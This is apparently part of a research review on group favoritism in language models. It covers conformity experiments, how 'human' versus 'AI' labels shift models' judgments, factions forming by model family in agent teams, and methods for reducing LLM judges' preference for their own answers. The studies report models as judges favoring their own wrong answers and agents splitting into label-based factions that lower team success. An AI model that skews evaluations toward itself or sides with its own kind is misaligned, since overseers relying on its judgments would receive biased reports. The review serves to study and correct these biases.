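The word may work like the reminders of loyalty that increase favoritism in people. But because one ordinary word changes the result this much, the result is weak evidence of how strongly a model favors groups in general.

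With a stake, the cue effect stayed small in every version, but the history effect was less stable. The plain-prose prompt reduced the history effect from 3.77 points to about zero in gpt-4.1-mini, and from 2.45 to 0.58 in gpt-4o. The effect stayed above 2 points in all four versions for nine of the stronger models, and Chen makes the full claim about history only for those nine. Most of the comparisons used eight societies per model, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction.

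### Accepting wrong answers from one's own group

An arbitrary label can also affect which answers a model accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted a 1990 conformity experiment on people. They told each of twelve open models that it belonged to Group Blue, then showed it seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer to a question.

| | Models | People in the 1990 experiment |
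| --- | --- | --- |
| No groups | 13.3% | 32% |
| Wrong answer from own group | 16.4% | 58% |
| Wrong answer from the other group | 4.2% | 8% |

The percentages are how often the models and the people adopted the wrong answer. Both followed their own group more and the other group less. The label mainly reduced the models' trust in outsiders, while people's trust in their own group rose by 26 points. Distrust made the models more accurate here because the others were always wrong, but it would presumably make them less accurate when outsiders were right.

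These models had no history with either group, so they could not have been copying loyalty they had observed. The result is evidence that a group label alone has some influence. The effect was much smaller when the models reasoned in writing before answering. They then adopted the wrong answer 6.7% of the time without groups, 8.0% when it came from their own group and 4.8% when it came from the other group.

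In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger differences, but their groups were not arbitrary. They told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B to play characters, such as a 35-year-old software engineer. Two other characters, one similar to the model's character and one not, then each suggested an answer to a question. In the main test, both answers were wrong.

The models gave up correct answers more often for the similar character's suggestion than for the different character's. This gap grew as the difference in similarity between the two characters increased. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, it rose from 4.3 to 20.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 0 to 35.5 for Qwen3-8B. The gap was much smaller when only one character made a suggestion. In that case, GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time from a similar character and 30.8% of the time from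 a different one.

When Lei and colleagues hid the descriptions of the other characters, the preference nearly disappeared. They conclude that the models were responding to identity, but the descriptions also contain information about expertise. In one example from the study, the engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist, and it would be reasonable to trust the data scientist more on many technical questions. A model playing an engineer might also be predicting which answer an engineer would choose.

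The study openly replaced Tajfel's arbitrary groups with similar characters. Unlike Billig and Tajfel's experiment on people, it had no random groups for comparison. It therefore shows that models trust characters like the one they are playing, which is a different effect from minimal-group favoritism.

### Which explanation fits the agents best

Most explanations of human favoritism concern people who know nothing about their group except its name. They could therefore also explain the cue effect in models, which is large only when nothing is at stake. A single sentence affects the results of the task without a stake, which suggests that the prompt acts as a hint about what the model should do. The cue effect would then be a demand effect, or the result of a learned norm that the hint triggers. The small cue effect that remains when there is a stake could have the same cause.

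Conformity to observed behavior explains the history effect better than any of the human theories does on its own. This resembles the idea that people follow learned norms, but here the agent learns the norm during the experiment. Conformity predicts favoritism after a polarized history, almost none after an egalitarian one, and a reversal after the counter-norm. The agent can also extend the norm to strangers through their labels.

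Social identity theory predicts that agents will try to make their own group look better than the other, which would give them no reason to join their group in enriching the other group. Self-projection has a similar problem, because an agent that assumed its group shared its own good qualities might become less sure of this after seeing the group's behavior, but would have little reason to prefer the other group by 9 points.

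A demand effect could still contribute, since agents might infer from the group names in the log that groups matter. But the egalitarian log contained the same names and produced almost no favoritism. A demand effect would therefore require agents to think the experimenter wants them to copy whatever they see, which would be hard to distinguish from conformity.

Expected reciprocity is the strongest rival explanation. Agents often gave it as their reason for staying in a group, and it would explain why stronger models preferred a generous outsider. It could also explain favoritism toward strangers if agents expected them to behave like the rest of their group. It less easily explains why agents that saw only their own past choices still favored their group. A combination of conformity and repayment of known individuals probably best explains most models' behavior, as Chen also suggests, though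 repayment may matter more than the word "conformity" implies.

Yamagishi and Mifune's method could help to measure how much of an agent's favoritism comes from expecting special treatment from its own group and how much from copying the group. After a polarized history, researchers could tell the agent that the recipient will never learn which group the agent belongs to. An agent that expects special treatment should then stop favoring its group, while one that copies the group should continue.

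### Whether the models recognize the experiment

Tajfel's experiments appear in many textbooks, so a model may have learned that people in arbitrary groups are supposed to favor their own. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that researchers can't tell whether apparently spontaneous behavior in groups of models is really spontaneous or reproduced from training data.

Chen replies that an agent reciting the textbook result would not favor the other group after seeing its own group do so. This answers the simplest form of the objection well. The minimal-group literature contains no well-known result for a model to repeat in which people favor the other group by 9 points, and the reversal was about the same size as the favoritism in the polarized condition.

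The reply works less well for the costless task, where removing the sentence "you receive nothing either way" made extreme favoritism much rarer. That sentence describes a distinctive feature of Tajfel's design, so it may have helped models recognize the experiment, though it may also just have made clear that self-interest was irrelevant. Recognition could also explain why newer models split evenly, if they identify a test of bias and give the answer that looks fair.

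A model may also have learned from psychology textbooks that people conform to their group, or from stories that newcomers copy those around them. It could then imitate conformity in a new situation without having memorized any particular result. The counter-norm script can't rule this out, because a model imitating a conformist would also reverse its favoritism.

Researchers could disguise the task so that the model is less likely to recognize it as a psychology experiment. An agent might assign computing time to jobs from two server clusters, with a log showing how other schedulers had treated each cluster and no mention of groups, points or participants. If the history effect persisted, it would not depend on the model recognizing the experiment. Researchers could also use a norm that people rarely follow, such as giving more to members whose codes end in an odd number. An agent that copied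 this norm as readily as group loyalty would probably be following the pattern in its log, regardless of what it had read about human groups.

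## What models do when a text or partner is labeled human, AI or their own

Even before an experiment begins, the labels "human" and "AI" mean more to a model than group names such as Blue and Gold, and they distinguish the model from its users. If models treated AIs as their own group, the label "AI" should raise their opinion of a text and make them more generous to a partner. Experimenters have mostly found that the label lowers a model's opinion or makes no clear difference. Models respond more favorably to labels that describe a text as their own work or another agent as a member of their own model family.

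### Literary exercises with true and false labels

Raymond Queneau's 1947 book *Exercises in Style* tells one trivial story in 99 styles. For *The human-authorship halo*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin chose 30 of these exercises, including a sonnet and a version in Cockney dialect. GPT-4 wrote a competing version of each from a plain account of the story and a short instruction. Then 556 people and 13 models, not including GPT-4, chose which of two versions fit the style better.

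The texts had no author labels, true labels or reversed labels. Each person saw only one of these arrangements, so nobody could notice a swap. The effect of the labels is:

shift = rate of choosing the machine text when its label says "human" − rate of choosing it when its label says "AI"

The percentages below are how often judges chose the machine text:

| Judges and labels | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift |
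| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Models, "award-winning AI" and "human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| 14 models judging texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

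Without labels, the 13 models chose the two sets of texts about equally often. With labels, every model leaned toward whichever text was labeled human, and more strongly than people did on average, whereas favoritism toward AIs would produce the opposite preference.

The original labels named GPT-4 and Queneau, so a judge might have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on models with the two other pairs of labels in the table. They describe the bias as comparable, but it was about a third smaller with the neutral labels than with the original ones, so Queneau's name probably explains some of the original shift. Haverals and Martin did not repeat the test on people, so their finding that models are 2.5 times as biased as people applies only to labels that mention Queneau.

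The last row comes from a second study, in which 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises and judged all 14 models' versions against Queneau's. The shift ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across the 196 combinations of judge and writer. Leaving out any one model changed the average by little more than two points, so the result does not depend on GPT-4's writing or on a single biased judge.

Because the judges always saw one human label and one AI label together, the experiment can't separate favoritism toward human authors from bias against AI ones. It does show that labels can outweigh a flaw in the text. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter *e*, but GPT-4's attempt uses it nine times. Models chose this faulty version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and 64% when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label, 18% of the time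 compared with 39%. Only about 30 people and 13 models judged this exercise under each set of labels. Still, people seem to have noticed the broken rule, while models are known to be poor at checking individual letters.

The models also explained their choices. GPT-4o mini called Queneau's Cockney "vibrant and lively" under the true labels and "overly exaggerated" under the reversed ones. In the second study, swapping the labels changed a model's choice in about a third of 5,846 pairs of judgments. When the choice changed, at least one reason given for the first text was almost always given for the other. Since the models chose first and explained afterward, these reasons may justify the choices rather than show what caused them.

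When a model made arguments about vocabulary and spelling under both sets of labels, it switched them from one text to the other in 31% of cases, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity. Labels may therefore matter less when a judge has a firmer basis in the text for its opinion.

### Trust in health advice

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied text and label independently, using answers to 150 health questions. Professionals had written one set, and GPT-4o wrote another of similar length and format. Any answer could be labeled "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated". Forty people without medical training each rated how much they trusted 12 answers, and eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task.

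These are people's average ratings on a five-point scale:

| Author of the answer | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals', but trusted any answer less when it was labeled as AI-written. All eight models showed the same two tendencies. Seven of them were judging another model's writing, so their higher ratings for GPT-4o's answers can't be due to a preference for their own work. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) also found both tendencies in a survey of 142 people.

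Sun and colleagues also tracked people's eye movements. People looked at the label more often when it said "human" and at the answer more often when the label said "AI", so a human label may have made them feel less need to check the answer.

Six open models gave more attention per token to the label than to the answer, and the difference was larger for human labels. They were also less certain of their ratings for answers labeled "AI". This resembles the human pattern but doesn't show that people and models reach their ratings in the same way. The label could get more attention per token because its few tokens are all relevant, while an answer includes many words that matter little to the rating.

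### When labels barely affect models

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that labels affected people much more than models, the reverse of what Haverals and Martin found. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because it is traditional. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no label.

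People rated the fallacious comments similarly without a label (2.40 out of 5 on average) and with the label "AI" (2.53), but higher with the label "human" (3.35). People who were told that the author was human, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others. Like the eye movements, this suggests that they checked less carefully. The label made little difference to comments with sound reasoning.

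GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments. Labels had a small overall effect on their ratings, but no two labels differed significantly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also taken part in the health experiment, where both trusted answers more when they were labeled human. The use of less biased models in one study therefore can't explain the different results.

The two tasks ask for different things. Whether to trust medical advice depends partly on who is giving it, so a judge has some reason to consider the label. Whether an argument is valid does not. A judge's rating can be thought of as a weighted average:

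rating = w × what the text shows + (1 − w) × what the label leads the judge to expect

If a judge can assess the text well, *w* is close to 1 and the label has little influence. This would explain why labels shifted models' judgments on a rule about letters, which models are bad at checking, but hardly shifted their judgments on fallacies. It would also explain why people who could see the forbidden letters resisted the label. The formula is only a rough summary of these results, and none of the researchers tested it directly. They could do so by varying how easy the same flaw is to detect and measuring whether the label effect changes.

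### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

A model may be biased against AI authors in general and still favor its own work. Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference using their sets of story ingredients, which have no writing style, and found almost none on average when the sets were unlabeled.

The raw scores varied much more. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets on the seven-point scale, though nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. A smaller Qwen model scored its own sets 0.90 points lower than other models' sets.

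The near-zero average depends partly on leaving out the two least discriminating judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. With all ten judges included, the average was 0.18 points, which was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the researchers allowed the strength of self-preference to differ between the ten judges. The evidence against a general preference is therefore fairly good, though it doesn't rule out a preference in particular models.

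For the labeled part, the researchers matched 40 pairs of sets per judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own sets and another model's set that the judge had scored similarly. Each set appeared once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model". The gap in scores between the two labels averaged 0.43 points, regardless of which model had made the set. It was larger for originality (0.53) than for coherence (0.29).

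The judges had already scored every set without a label, so their scores can show whether "your own" raised ratings or "another language model" lowered them:

| Judge | Change with "your own" | Change with "another language model" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
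| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Every judge gave higher scores with the label "your own" than with "another language model". Compared with no label, "your own" raised scores by 0.15 points on average and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28, so the lower scores for other models made up about two thirds of the gap. Eight of the ten judges scored sets significantly lower with the label "another language model" than with no label, which general favoritism toward AIs would not explain.

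The experiment never labeled a set as a person's selection, so it can't show whether judges lowered their scores because the set came from a machine or because it came from someone else. If a set with that label lost no points, the penalty would be specific to other AIs.

The higher scores for "your own" need not reflect favoritism either. According to the label, the judge has already picked these ingredients as the most useful ones on the list. A low score would contradict that choice, so the judge may just be staying consistent.

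Chae and colleagues repeated the test with complete research proposals to see whether the effect extended to ordinary text. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in one style. The label "your own" raised a proposal's overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale compared with "another language model". As a share of the scale, this increase is less than a third of the shift for story ingredients. The true author again made no significant difference.

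The label also raised novelty scores by 0.24 points and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. If the judge simply favored its own work, all three scores should have risen. The judge may instead associate the label with proposals that are more original but harder to carry out.

When a label names a specific model, that model's reputation also affects the judgment. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Muskan Saraf and others in which three commercial models judged blog posts. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. Chae and colleagues also cite a study in which judges favored experts most, followed by humans, language models and unknown sources. Both results look more like effects of credibility than of group favoritism, which should lead a model to favor its own kind most.

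### Sharing points with agents and with humans

Labels might affect generosity differently from judgments of quality. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 agents based on GPT-4o mini. In one condition, they divided the agents at random into two groups. In the other, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human.

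An agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff matrix, much like the ones Tajfel gave to schoolboys. Column 7 treated both recipients equally, and lower columns favored the agent's own group. The researchers varied how much the other recipient lost for each point that the agent's own group gained. These are the average columns when the recipients came from different groups:

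| Loss to the other recipient per point gained | Other group: agents | Other group: humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, agents chose columns close to 7. They clearly favored their own group over another group of agents, but treated a group of humans as fairly as their own. In the matrix where gains and losses were equal, the average choice gave about 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other, a 62% share for their own group that is close to the 59% among Tajfel's schoolboys.

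Agents favored their own group more when doing so took fewer points from the other recipient. In the third matrix, they both rewarded their own group and penalized the other recipient, with an average choice near the column that gave 11 points to the former and took 10 from the latter. But the agents gave up no points of their own by doing this, and in other experiments a bare group label had a much smaller effect when agents could keep the points.

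The favoritism disappeared when the other group was described as human. If being an AI counted as group membership, that description should have increased favoritism, because the two groups would then have differed in more than name. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing to favor their own group, and separately learn a norm of treating people well. This restraint depended on the agent believing that its partner was human.

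The experiment is a weak test of loyalty to AIs because the prompts described the agents as pupils at a boarding school. One agent gave supporting a classmate as the reason for its choice. It may have been working out how a schoolchild would treat a rival group, without considering that the members were AIs. Being told the others were human may then have suggested that real people could lose something.

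The instructions also said that an agent's final outcome would depend on how others allocated points to it. As with Tajfel's schoolboys, an agent that expected favors from its own group might have favored it in return. A clearer test would tell agents that they are AIs and put humans and AIs in both groups. An agent's choice between a human in its own group and an AI in the other would then show whether group membership or the kind of partner affects its allocations more.

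### Teams divided by model family

AIs can also divide into groups among themselves. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed teams of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models, such as Qwen and Gemma. The teams played two games in which all members succeeded or failed together. In one, the team had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, it repeatedly voted to remove a member until only a few were left. In every round, each agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice.

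The researchers looked for clusters of agents that adopted one another's votes, and measured how closely these clusters matched the model families on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). When agents didn't know one another's families, the scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. When they did, the scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.53 in the leader election and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the removal game.

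The clusters followed the visible labels rather than the models behind them. When the researchers shuffled the family names, so that a Qwen agent might be labeled Gemma, the clusters mostly matched the false names. Color names such as teal and coral also produced clusters, and in the removal game these matched the labels with scores as high as 0.95. The reputations of the companies behind the models therefore can't explain the effect.

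Similar writing styles can't easily explain the clusters either. Agents found messages from their own model family slightly more predictable than other messages, but this was also true in the teams without labels, where no clusters formed. The labels changed how much probability an agent gave to voting as another agent had. The experiment thus separates the effect of familiarity from that of labels, and the clusters depended on the labels.

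The clusters hurt the teams' performance. Across the cooperative tasks, showing the labels increased the number of rounds by 30% on average and the text agents generated by 55%, and lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%. In a version where the elected leader's answer to a difficult science question counted for the whole team, teams with labels gave about 10% fewer correct answers.

Del Giudice and colleagues call this factionalism, but agents may have been using the labels to coordinate. When a team must agree on one of nine nearly identical candidates, agents have little basis for choosing, and a family name gives them one. If the agents in each family start by voting for one of its members, the team will split even if no agent prefers its own kind. Agents cast their first votes before reading any messages, so those votes could help separate the effect of the label from the effect of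 agents copying those who already agree with them.

The removal game ended when the number of survivors was no larger than the smallest family, so all the survivors could come from one family. This rule could have encouraged agents to vote by family, though the leader election had no such rule and still produced clusters.

All the agents in these teams were AIs, yet they still split up by color. A model may therefore favor agents that share its label without favoring AIs over people. The researchers tested fairly small models, not the leading commercial ones.

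### How machine style can win while the "AI" label loses

Models chose machine-written pitches more often than people did when no label named the author, but they often rate a text lower when a label says an AI wrote it. Both can be true because a text's style and its label can have separate effects. In the health experiment, people rated GPT-4o's answers 0.22 to 0.25 points higher than professionals' because of the text, and rated any answer 0.11 to 0.14 points lower when it was labeled "AI". With truthful labels, GPT-4o's answers therefore still scored higher than professionals', at 3.78 against 3.67.

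When the label has the larger effect, models prefer the human text. In the 14-model study of Queneau's exercises, the same models chose the machine version 54.5% of the time without labels and 39.9% of the time with true labels.

Training could plausibly produce both tendencies. Preference training may lead a chatbot to favor the style it writes in, while the many complaints in its training data that AI writing is shallow or unreliable could lead it to judge text more harshly when the text is labeled as AI-written. Haverals and Martin suggest a similar explanation for the label's effect, and add that training on human preferences may teach models to defer to people. Researchers could separate these influences by comparing a model before and after preference training.

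The label results also count against the idea that models favor unlabeled machine-written pitches because they recognize them as AI-written. If recognition worked like an "AI" label, it should usually lower the pitch's rating or leave it unchanged. Better writing or a familiar style is therefore a more likely explanation. A model might still favor a pitch it recognizes as its own, since the label "your own" raised scores.

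None of these experiments labeled product pitches, which leaves a gap in this inference. A model might penalize an AI that writes literature or gives medical advice, but not one that describes a product. Repeating the pitch experiment with true labels, false labels and no labels would show whether the penalty also applies to pitches.

### A comparison with stated and implicit attitudes

People can also seem to hold two opposite attitudes toward the same group. Psychologists often infer *implicit attitudes* from reaction times, such as how quickly someone sorts a group's members together with pleasant words. The results often differ from what the same person says about the group. A model that chooses machine-written prose but marks down text labeled "AI" looks similar, as if it had a hidden liking for machines and had learned to deny it.

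The comparison is weak because the model's two responses may concern different things. A reaction-time test and a questionnaire can both measure attitudes toward the same group, but a model can prefer clear, conventional prose without having any attitude toward machines. For example, a shopper might prefer a supermarket's own cola in a blind tasting but choose a famous brand when she can see the cans. If she likes the flavor of the first and trusts the name of the second, her blind choice isn't evidence of a hidden loyalty to supermarkets.

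The experiments on models also measured the effects of style and label with the same kind of response, usually a deliberate choice or a score, and none compared an automatic reaction with a considered one. The two tendencies can even appear in a single answer, when a model rates a machine text labeled as machine-written above a human text labeled as human-written, but below the same machine text labeled as human-written.

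Researchers could test whether models have anything like an implicit preference for machines by asking them to rate unlabeled texts of matched style and quality, then guess who wrote each one. The comparison with implicit attitudes would be more convincing if a model gave higher ratings to the texts it attributed to machines but lower ratings to texts labeled "AI". The researchers would have to vary the clues to authorship themselves, because a model might attribute a text to an AI because it already favored the text.

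## Correcting for familiarity in people and in models

People can reduce the influence of familiarity on their judgments, but they seldom remove it. Similarly, instructions, rewriting and panels of judges can reduce language models' preference for their own style, but part of it usually remains. A correction can also go too far and lead a model acting as a judge to reject good answers because they are its own.

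### What a person needs to correct a bias

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke wrote that to correct an unwanted influence on her judgment, a person has to notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and rough size, and be able to adjust. Suppose a teacher gives essays in neat handwriting two extra marks. If she doesn't notice, she won't adjust the marks. If she notices but thinks neatness added only half a mark, she will correct too little, and if she thinks it added four, she will mark neat writers too low.

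Wilson and Brekke reviewed attempts to make people aware of such influences. They report, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), that awareness sometimes eliminated the bias and sometimes led people to adjust too little. People can also overcorrect. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, 83 students did a separate task that brought a relevant trait to mind, then judged a person whose behavior had good and bad sides. Students reminded of that task judged the person in the opposite direction from the trait, while the others judged in line with it.

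Motivation alone is not enough to correct for familiarity. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite a study in which repetition made statements seem truer even when people had a financial incentive to judge them accurately.

A model often can't meet the first condition, because it may not be able to report what influenced its choice. When swapping the author labels on literary texts changed which text models chose, the models justified the new choice with the same reasons. A correction that asks the model to find its own bias may therefore fail at the first step. The human experiments on discounting don't carry over easily to models either, because they gave people another explanation for a feeling they could notice.

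The other conditions may be easier for models to meet. An instruction can take the place of motivation, and researchers can measure a bias's direction and size over thousands of judgments. They still have to test whether a model can then adjust by the right amount.

### Warnings and instructions

Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told people about the illusory truth effect and asked them to prevent it by considering whether they had already seen each statement. The warning made no significant difference. In a second experiment, they added reminders and questions to check that people had understood. The effect then shrank but did not disappear, and people showed no sign of overcorrecting.

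A simpler warning can work if it comes early enough. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, had people read obscure claims, such as that walruses use their tusks mainly for mating. Later, people judged these claims and some new ones. The researchers varied whether and when they warned people that some or half of the claims were false. These are the shares of claims that people judged true:

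| Experiment | Warning | New claims | Repeated claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 students, after 3–6 days | None | 51% | 70% |
| | Before reading | 51% | 60% |
| 282 people, after 20 minutes | None | 48% | 78% |
| | Before judging only | 46% | 80% |
| | Before reading and judging | 53% | 65% |
| 404 people, after 20 minutes | Before judging only | 49% | 76% |
| | Before reading and judging | 50% | 61% |

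Warning people before they read the claims reduced the effect of repetition by about half or more, but warning them only before they judged the claims did not reduce it. Across the three experiments, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations with an early warning, 1.55 with only a late one and 1.42 with none.

The early warning lowered people's belief in the claims they had read earlier, whether or not these were true, and did not make them better at telling true claims from false ones. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) also found that a warning lowered ratings of repeated statements but not of new ones. Labels on individual claims can do more. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the label "false" eliminated the illusory truth effect, while a note that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact. But a "false"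 label gives people the answer, so they no longer need to correct for familiarity.

In their hiring study, Xu and colleagues told the models judging résumés not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written them, and to "Focus only on the quality of the content." After controlling for quality, they found that GPT-4o's bias toward its own summaries fell from 82 to 61 percentage points, DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30.

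If this bias worked like the effect of repetition on people, the instruction should have had little effect. A model becomes familiar with its own style during training, so an instruction in the prompt comes after the exposure, like the late warnings in Jalbert and colleagues' experiments. Restarting the conversation can't change that order, but it does let researchers put a warning before claims that are repeated within a prompt.

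The models may instead have been following a habit, such as choosing the more polished text, that an instruction can partly override. Xu and colleagues think the instruction made it harder for the models to recognize their own writing, but did not test recognition. The models may also have inferred from the instruction that a preference for AI text was unwelcome, and chosen more human summaries without judging them any better. Researchers could check this by giving the same instruction with pairs in which the machine-written summary is clearly better. If the models then chose the human one more often, they would be overcorrecting.

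### Judging accuracy from the start

Another way to protect people is to have them judge whether a claim is true when they first see it. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) showed people false statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard." Some people first rated how interesting the statements were, and others rated how true they were. Both groups then rated the truth of these statements and new ones.

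In the third of four experiments, 68 students also took a quiz at the end, which showed which of the correct answers they knew. These are their average truth ratings for false statements on a six-point scale:

| First task | Student knew the answer | New | Repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate interest | Yes | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Rate interest | No | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Rate truth | Yes | 2.44 | 2.32 |
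| Rate truth | No | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Judging truth first removed the effect of repetition only when students knew the answer. A fourth experiment found a similar pattern after two days. Brashier and colleagues conclude that the first judgment leads people to use knowledge they would otherwise neglect.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that people may not need prior knowledge of a claim to resist the effect of repetition. They used claims about invented brands, so nobody could have known which were true. In the first experiment, 527 people just read the claims and later rated repeated ones as truer than new ones. In the second, people judged the claims' truth from the start, and repetition had no effect.

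People in the second experiment may have remembered their first ratings and repeated them. Brashier and colleagues told their participants not to worry about matching earlier ratings, which could explain why repetition still affected claims the participants knew nothing about. Ye and colleagues found a small average effect across such studies, which suggests that early judgments remove most of the illusion but not always all of it.

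The closest equivalent for a model is to make it reason or check explicit criteria before it gives a verdict. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference in judges that checked simple requirements, and more reasoning made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues compared three judges built on the same Qwen model. The ordinary version overrated its own answers by 2.6 percentage points. Of the two versions trained to reason at length, one overrated its own answers by 4.8 points and the other by 0.6.

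*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also examined judges that reasoned step by step about math problems. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, appeared to favor their own wrong answers by about 46 points. Controlling for guesswork reduced this preference to 18 to 19 points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no preference after the same control.

Brashier and colleagues found that checking a claim protects people from the effect of familiarity most reliably when they know the answer. This suggests why reasoning may not help a model. A model that has solved a problem incorrectly may make the same mistake when it checks the solution, so its reasoning can reinforce its preference for the wrong answer.

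### Hiding a model's own style

If a judge favors its own writing because of how it is worded, changing the wording should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Models picked an answer and explained it briefly, then judged pairs of answers. Only one answer in each pair was correct, so the researchers could see when a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one.

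They then had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the change and saw no difference in quality. Most judges nevertheless became better at rejecting their own wrong answers. The table shows four of the nine judges, with their accuracy when their own answer was wrong and how often they recognized their own answers:

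| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recognition before | Recognition after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27% | 34% | 8% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 29% | 32% | 67% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28% | 31% | 76% | 73% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61% | 64% | 46% | 43% |

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement mainly to reduced self-recognition. Among their five main judges, recognition correlated with preference for wrong answers (0.63). Synonyms also affected a judge more when they replaced words in its own answer than in another model's. But Mistral Small, which had hardly ever recognized its own answers, improved the most of these four.

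Mahbub and Feng's test on computer programs raises the same doubt. They had another model restyle a judge's faulty programs without changing what the programs did. Llama 3.3 70B then correctly preferred GPT-3.5's program in 55% of cases, up from 23%, although it recognized its own programs about 14% of the time before and after. The percentages imply only about 22 programs, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that something other than recognition can affect a judge's preference.

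Familiarity is a plausible explanation. Mahbub and Feng chose small word changes partly because such changes tend to raise a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. The synonyms may therefore have made an answer both less predictable to the judge and harder for it to recognize. The experiment can't separate these effects.

This correction can also reduce accuracy when the judge's own answer is right. Across all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five main judges, had the largest drop, 2.8 percentage points.

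### Giving the rival answer the same style

Mahbub and Feng expected to reduce the bias further by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. But judges favored their own wrong answers more often than before any rewriting. The researchers suggest that once the difference in style was gone, judges chose the answer they agreed with.

A judge that does this isn't necessarily favoring itself. If it misread the passage, it will choose the answer that fits that misreading, no matter who wrote it. Changing the wording can't fully correct such a mistake.

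Psychologists have found a way to correct people's bias toward their existing beliefs. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty read studies that supported and opposed it. They told some people to be fair and unbiased, and others to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The second instruction corrected people's bias toward studies they agreed with, but the first did not.

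One of Mahbub and Feng's tests resembles this remedy. They had each judge write an explanation for the other model's answer, and the other model write one for the judge's. The three stronger judges then chose the other model's correct answer more often, even though it contradicted their original choice. Making the case for the opposing answer may have helped, as it does for people. But each judge wrote its explanation separately and then read it as part of the other model's answer, so it may just have preferred its own wording. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by having a third model paraphrase both explanations.

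The two weaker judges became less accurate in this test. They kept their own wrong answers more often when the other model had written the explanation for them. Arguing for the opposite answer may therefore help only judges that can write a good explanation.

### Rewriting everything in machine style

Rewriting every text before judging it seems like a simple solution to a preference for machine-written text. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a pair, Llama 3.1 70B's overrating of its own answers fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points, much as the smaller Llama model's had. An employer could likewise have one model rewrite every résumé summary before another compares them.

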